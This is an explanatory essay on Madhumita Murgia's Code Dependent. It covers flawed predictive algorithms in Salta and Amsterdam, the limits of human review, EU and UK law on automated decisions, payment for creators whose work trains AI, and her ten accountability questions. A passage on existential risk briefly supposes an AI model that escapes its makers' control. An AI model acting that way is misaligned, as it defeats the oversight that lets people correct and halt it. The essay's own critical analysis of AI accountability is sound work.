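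The claimed accuracy was also inflated. In *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory (LIAA) examined a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted online. They explain that the developer had too few examples of pregnant girls, so he generated extra ones that were near-copies of the real records. This is a normal technique, but he did it before splitting the data into one part for training the model and another for testing it. Near-copies of the training records therefore ended up in the test data, as if a student had seen most of the exam questions in advance.

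The laboratory considered two other faults more basic. Families often hide teenage pregnancies or end them secretly, so the survey probably missed more of them in some social groups than in others. The survey also recorded a girl's living conditions at the time it asked whether she was or had been pregnant. To predict a pregnancy five years ahead, the developers needed data from five years before it.

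Murgia draws a different and better lesson. Miller reports in *Guilt by Algorithm*, a review of the book, that the system marked one family in three as likely to have a teenage pregnancy, and nearly three quarters in some areas. If so many families need help, a government can improve clinics, schools and jobs for the whole district without ranking the girls who live there, and that would be true even if the model were perfect.

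### When the doctor keeps the decision

Ashita Singh, the doctor in rural India, uses the tuberculosis software qTrack only as a second opinion and makes the diagnosis herself. Murgia told Esquire Singapore that we should all see AI this way, as something that adds to what people already do well.

A human can correct a machine only if there is something to check its output against. Singh has advantages that no official in Salta had. She can examine the patient, and a laboratory test can show within days or weeks whether the software was right. If it was, there is a treatment. Nobody can test a twelve-year-old for a robbery he might commit at seventeen, and if he never commits it, the city may credit its own intervention.

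But Murgia also hopes such tools will screen people who can't reach a doctor, and those patients would have no Singh to overrule the software. She worries about a two-class system in which human care becomes a premium product and everyone else gets the app. The worry is reasonable, but without the app, someone with tuberculosis may never be diagnosed and may die of a disease that could have been cured.

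Murgia thinks the stakes should decide whether to use AI at all. A tool that suggests ideas or summarises a meeting can make mistakes without doing much harm, but one that affects somebody's health, job or liberty shouldn't be in use "until you know for sure how to audit the systems". That standard is too strict, because we don't know for sure how to audit judges or doctors, and waiting also leads to deaths. A fairer rule would require evidence, before wide use, that the system does better than current practice, and continued checks on its results afterwards. Neither requires knowing how the system works internally. The Buenos Aires researchers found the fault in Salta's test from a description of the method, and Murgia told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that governments can measure a system's effects even if the technology keeps changing.

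### What the law offers

Murgia doesn't trust companies to set their own limits. She told Esquire Singapore that dozens of codes of conduct had appeared in five years, all of them self-regulating, and that a profit-driven company can't be the one to define what is ethical. She thinks the limits have to come "via the law".

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force in Europe since 2018, already restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions by contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The weakness is the word "solely", because Amsterdam could point to its manual checks, and any organisation can hire someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

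The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed that gap. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The maker of the score then has to answer for it as well as the lender. In February 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

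The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to Murgia's principle. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and the Act mentions automation bias. Someone harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask what part it played and what the main reasons were. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May of that year negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter, which the European Commission's original proposal for a delay didn't cover, so it arguably applies already. But anyone who uses it now may be asking about a system whose maker doesn't yet have to keep the records needed for a good explanation.

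Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make important decisions by computer alone in many more situations and keeps the tighter restrictions mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People must still be told about the decision and can contest it before a human. The Act improves on the GDPR in one respect. It treats a decision as solely automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement, which should not include simply approving the computer's output.

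None of these laws would clearly have helped most of the boys in Amsterdam. The AI Act has banned predicting crime purely from profiling since February 2025, but the city also required an arrest, so the ban may not apply. Simple counting by rules that people wrote probably isn't AI under the Act. Rights that depended on how serious a decision is, whatever technology produced it, would fit Murgia's argument better.

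### Does a human check help?

All these laws assume that a human reviewer will notice errors, but reviewers often don't. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Training may not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a course in using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for those who received sound advice.

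Murgia's argument is weaker if the software is better than the human reviewer, because the reviewer may overrule correct decisions. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better and to hurt when the AI was.

The answer depends on the task. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied a randomised trial of risk scores for bail decisions in Wisconsin. The scores didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following the scores alone would generally have been worse. That supports keeping a human in charge in the kind of case that worries Murgia most. Software did help in a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, with final results in 2026. It determined whether one or two radiologists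 should read each scan and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the software found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with the usual two readers, and false alarms were no more common. Radiologists still made the decisions, but the trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show how much they added.

A human reviewer is most useful when they have information the software lacks. Someone who approves 200 scores a day has roughly the same information as the software, but someone hearing an appeal may learn that a school recorded the wrong child as absent, an error that more computing power would not have revealed. It would make sense to spend less on routine sign-offs and more on appeals, with a reviewer who looks at the facts before seeing the score. Many people won't appeal, particularly those with the least time and money, so the organisation should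 also check a random sample of decisions.

Naming one person also risks blaming the wrong one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a system they barely control. If the named person is a junior caseworker who can't change the software and has four minutes per file, Murgia's principle would protect the institution by shifting blame to the caseworker. The named person should be senior enough to switch the system off, and the institution should pay for the harm in any case.

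Murgia's argument for accountability holds even if AI outperforms people. Speaking about consultants and journalists in July 2024, she said AI was "never going to be as good as the best of us". She had already told the Washington AI Network that AI was better than most radiologists at diagnosing breast cancer. As a general rule, the July claim was doubtful then and is untenable now, but her argument doesn't depend on it. The best surgeon in the country still has to get consent and answer for negligence, and a system that is right 99 times in 100 still gets one person's case wrong, in a way that everybody else will find hard to believe.

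Her demand for a human alternative is easier to challenge. A patient should usually be free to choose a doctor who is less accurate than an automated system, because the patient bears the risk. But if a defendant could choose a less accurate bail decision, someone else might be harmed.

### Present harms and existential risk

Murgia thinks debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity in the far future distracts from the harm it already does. She complained to Hendrix that people seem more comfortable with that debate than with asking whom AI is failing now. She attributed this to a tendency among the technology's creators to look past messy human problems.

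In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI didn't make people less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than existential risk did. The study didn't examine how ministers spend their time, though, and a government has a limited number of officials who understand AI.

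People who worry about catastrophe also reply that both problems call for oversight of the same companies. Outside audits, incident reports and the power to halt a dangerous system would help whether the danger is a biased hiring tool or a model that escapes its makers' control. This is a good answer when a large AI company supplies the system, but it does much less for a boy in Amsterdam, because an inspector sent to OpenAI or Google would not examine a city office that adds up arrests.

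## What are Murgia's ten questions, and what can asking them achieve?

Murgia ends *Code Dependent* with ten questions that anyone can ask of an AI system and the people behind it. In a passage quoted by Open Magazine, she presents them as a checklist to help readers "reclaim some agency". She asks them herself whenever she encounters an AI tool, and offers them to people who want to use such tools, protest against them or just understand them.

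Murgia modelled her list on the DiVincenzo criteria, a short set of conditions that a quantum computer has to meet. She told Hendrix that her husband, who worked in quantum physics, used to talk about them. The physicist David DiVincenzo published them in their best-known form in 2000, long before anyone had a practical machine. The builders of a quantum computer must be able to add more quantum bits, set them to a known starting state, keep them stable for much longer than an operation takes, perform a full range of operations on them, and read individual bits at the end. DiVincenzo added two more conditions for sending quantum information from place to place, which makes the seven that Murgia remembers.

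The comparison with DiVincenzo's criteria slightly overstates what Murgia's list can do. Engineers can use his criteria to tell when they have succeeded, because a physicist can measure whether a quantum bit stays stable for long enough. No instrument can measure whether $3 an hour is a fair wage in Nairobi. Murgia's questions mostly give people issues to debate, which is still useful if nobody was debating them before.

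Murgia admits in the book that her questions are less grand than the Rome Call for AI Ethics or the Bletchley Declaration. The Rome Call is a set of principles that the Vatican launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's food agency. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the risks of the most advanced AI. Both are promises by powerful organisations, with no penalty for breaking them and nothing for an outsider to do. Murgia, who distrusts self-regulation, told the Washington AI Network that she didn't know who would adopt a set of principles drawn up by a UN group, or "how much water they hold". Her questions have no more legal force than the Rome Call, but they don't depend on companies agreeing to sign.

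### Who could answer

Murgia described about half of the list to Hendrix, and Earthbound Report's *Book review* adds one more subject. Together, the two accounts cover data workers' pay, payment for creators' work, whether people are told that AI is in use, who oversees the results, whether people can appeal or use a human alternative, and whether the tool meets the rules for comparable devices.

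An AI company can say what it pays for data labelling and for the books and music it trains on. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a benefits office, can say whether AI played a part in a decision, who checks the results and how to appeal. Only a legislature can set minimum pay for labellers or require a system to pass particular tests before anyone uses it.

Murgia asks whether you can know for sure that an AI tool isn't breaking rules you would apply to other devices or systems. How useful the answer is depends on whom you ask. Legislators have largely settled the question for software that reads X-rays, which usually counts as a medical device and needs approval. Software that ranks benefit claims has no equivalent regulator, so a claimant learns very little when an official truthfully says it breaks no device rules.

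Disclosure also has limits. Murgia told the Washington AI Network that companies whose tools make realistic fakes have a responsibility to help people tell what is AI-generated. That would help a voter who sees a doctored speech, but it does much less for the women in her book whose faces appeared in fake pornography. They already knew the images were false. Murgia told LSE Business Review that they still dreamed about the images, took medication for anxiety and changed their hair so that nobody would recognise them. Some got tattoos so that their bodies would have something the fakes didn't show. A label leaves the pictures online, and these women needed someone to take them down.

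### What creators are owed

Murgia thinks that writers, musicians and artists should be paid when companies train AI on their work. She told Esquire Singapore that the subject "hits hard" because she reports on it and it also affects her. She told the Washington AI Network that the FT's licensing deal with OpenAI didn't bother her. She said the paper's reasoning was that OpenAI had already scraped its articles, so the FT might as well get paid. She found it hard to see how anyone could price decades of a newspaper's archive. Publishers have mostly kept their prices secret, which makes it even harder for the next publisher to know whether it is charging too little.

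The best-known price comes from a piracy dispute in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 500,000 pirated books it had used to train its models. This was a settlement and set no general price for training, although Pursuit's *Human remixes pay creatives, AI just pays shareholders* says the company was "ordered" to pay. The judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that training on the books was "fair use", which American copyright law allows without payment. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. On that reasoning, a company could buy a second-hand novel for $5 and train on it without the novelist receiving anything, even a royalty on the sale.

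Many authors also got none of the money. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, many of them duplicates, but a book qualified only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Many foreign authors had never had a reason to register.

Other courts haven't agreed on a rule. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in San Francisco ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but said that they had made the wrong arguments and that training without permission would often be illegal. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. A week later a court in Munich decided that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so had copied them. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Murgia was glad that such a prominent institution had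 taken a stand, though she thought the result might just be a financial deal.

Licensing deals have been quicker than court judgments, but they favour sellers with large archives and good lawyers. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. No AI company is going to negotiate like that with an individual poet, so collective licensing would suit poets better. Radio stations already pay for music this way, with one fee to a body that divides it among songwriters. British licensing bodies have been working on a similar licence for AI training, though individual payments would probably be small.

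If training data costs hundreds of millions of dollars, OpenAI and Google can pay for it but a start-up can't, which would add to the concentration of power that worries Murgia. Fees that rise with a company's revenue would reduce this problem but not remove it. An illustrator could also receive $3,000 and still get no commissions the next year. Pursuit points out that compensation for past copying, while essential, doesn't address the threat that generative AI poses to many creative careers.

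### Asking about a benefits claim

Suppose a woman in Britain claims Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Software flags her claim as likely fraud, and an official holds back her money while someone investigates. The example is realistic because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to pick out suspicious requests for advance payments.

She would first want to know whether AI was involved. Data protection law lets her request the personal data the department holds about her, free of charge, and the department normally has a month to reply. That data should include any risk score attached to her name. But the department can withhold data if releasing it would make fraud harder to prevent, and a fraud team will often think it would. She can also send a freedom of information request about the system in general, which the department has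 20 working days to answer. A similar exemption applies, though the department must weigh the public interest in telling her.

It is easier to find out who is responsible, because the department answers for its decisions no matter who wrote the software, and a minister answers for the department in Parliament.

Her right to a human alternative is better than Murgia's readers might expect, but it comes late. If the department refuses her claim, she can ask it to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, where people will look at her evidence. She can't appeal against the ranking, because being chosen for a check isn't a decision about her benefit. If the check clears her after six weeks without money, there may be nothing left to appeal against. She can complain to the department, and eventually ask her MP to send the complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, but neither will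 get her the money in time to pay her rent.

Equality law is her best tool for the question about comparable rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. A claimant can therefore ask the DWP for its own checks on bias.

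The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain the department's fairness analysis of its system for advance payments. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how the system picked people for investigation. The department withheld which groups were disadvantaged so that fraudsters couldn't exploit the information. It also said that a human always made the final decision and that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination. The charity therefore learned that the system treated groups differently, but a disabled claimant still couldn't tell whether it put her at a disadvantage.

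She would probably get no useful answers to the questions about data workers and creators. Freedom of information law covers public bodies, not their suppliers. Large companies operating in Britain must publish a yearly statement about slavery in their supply chains, but it needn't include labellers' pay. A fraud model trained on old benefit claims may not have used labellers or novels. If the department bought a chatbot to summarise her file, both questions would matter, but she would have no legal right to an answer.

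### Does asking work?

Britain has tried to publish some answers before anyone asks. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a form explaining what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it, what data it needs and who is responsible for it. The government made this compulsory for its central departments in February 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that there had been only 33 records as of January, although more than a third of 87 public bodies had told the National Audit Office in a 2023 survey that they were already using AI. The register has grown since, but it allows exemptions much like those in freedom of information law, so fraud tools are among those a department is more likely to leave out.

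MPs can put written questions to ministers, but a minister can decline to answer if finding the information would cost too much. People whose freedom of information requests are refused can appeal to a tribunal, but this can take a long time. In December 2023 Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser with a professional reason to persist, asked the tax authority, HMRC, about its use of AI in checking claims for research tax relief. HMRC first said that it held relevant information but wouldn't release it, and later that it would neither confirm nor deny having any. In August 2025, twenty months after his request, a tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information.

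Asking questions can also improve a system or stop a bad purchase. PoliticsHome's *How To Avoid Concreting Cowpats (And Other AI BS)*, which offers its own questions about AI in government, says that representatives of deaf organisations challenged the shortcomings of a sign-language system and saved the public sector money. Its questions start at an earlier stage than the ones Murgia described to Hendrix, with what kind of AI is on offer, what problem it is supposed to solve and whether it works. Those are good questions to ask first, because a fair appeals process doesn't justify buying software that doesn't work.

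In these cases, the people who got useful answers were a legal charity, a tax adviser and organised groups of deaf people. None was a lone claimant with no income. The main objection to Murgia's list is that it makes people who can't compel a reply responsible for holding AI to account. This objection fits Murgia's own description of how company secrecy defeats individuals. The Wire's reviewer, Huzaifa Omair Siddiqi, went further and argued that questions about AI ethics, including hers, obscure an essentially political problem.

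Murgia told Hendrix that the questions sit above regulation and policy but should help to inform them. That answers Siddiqi fairly well, because who gets paid and who can appeal are already political questions. It answers the other objection only if legislators act on the list. They could require a benefits office to state in its first letter that software had selected the claim, name the official responsible and explain how to get the money released quickly. The claimant would then have answers to three of the questions without asking, and the office would break the law by leaving them out.

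Until then, the questions will do most good when buyers ask them. A claimant can't make a software company explain itself, but a department about to spend several million pounds can refuse to sign until it does. South Wales Police could have asked for evidence about bias before it put the cameras on the street. It would have been in a much stronger position than Ed Bridges, the Cardiff man who had to take the force to court to show that nobody had properly checked for bias.
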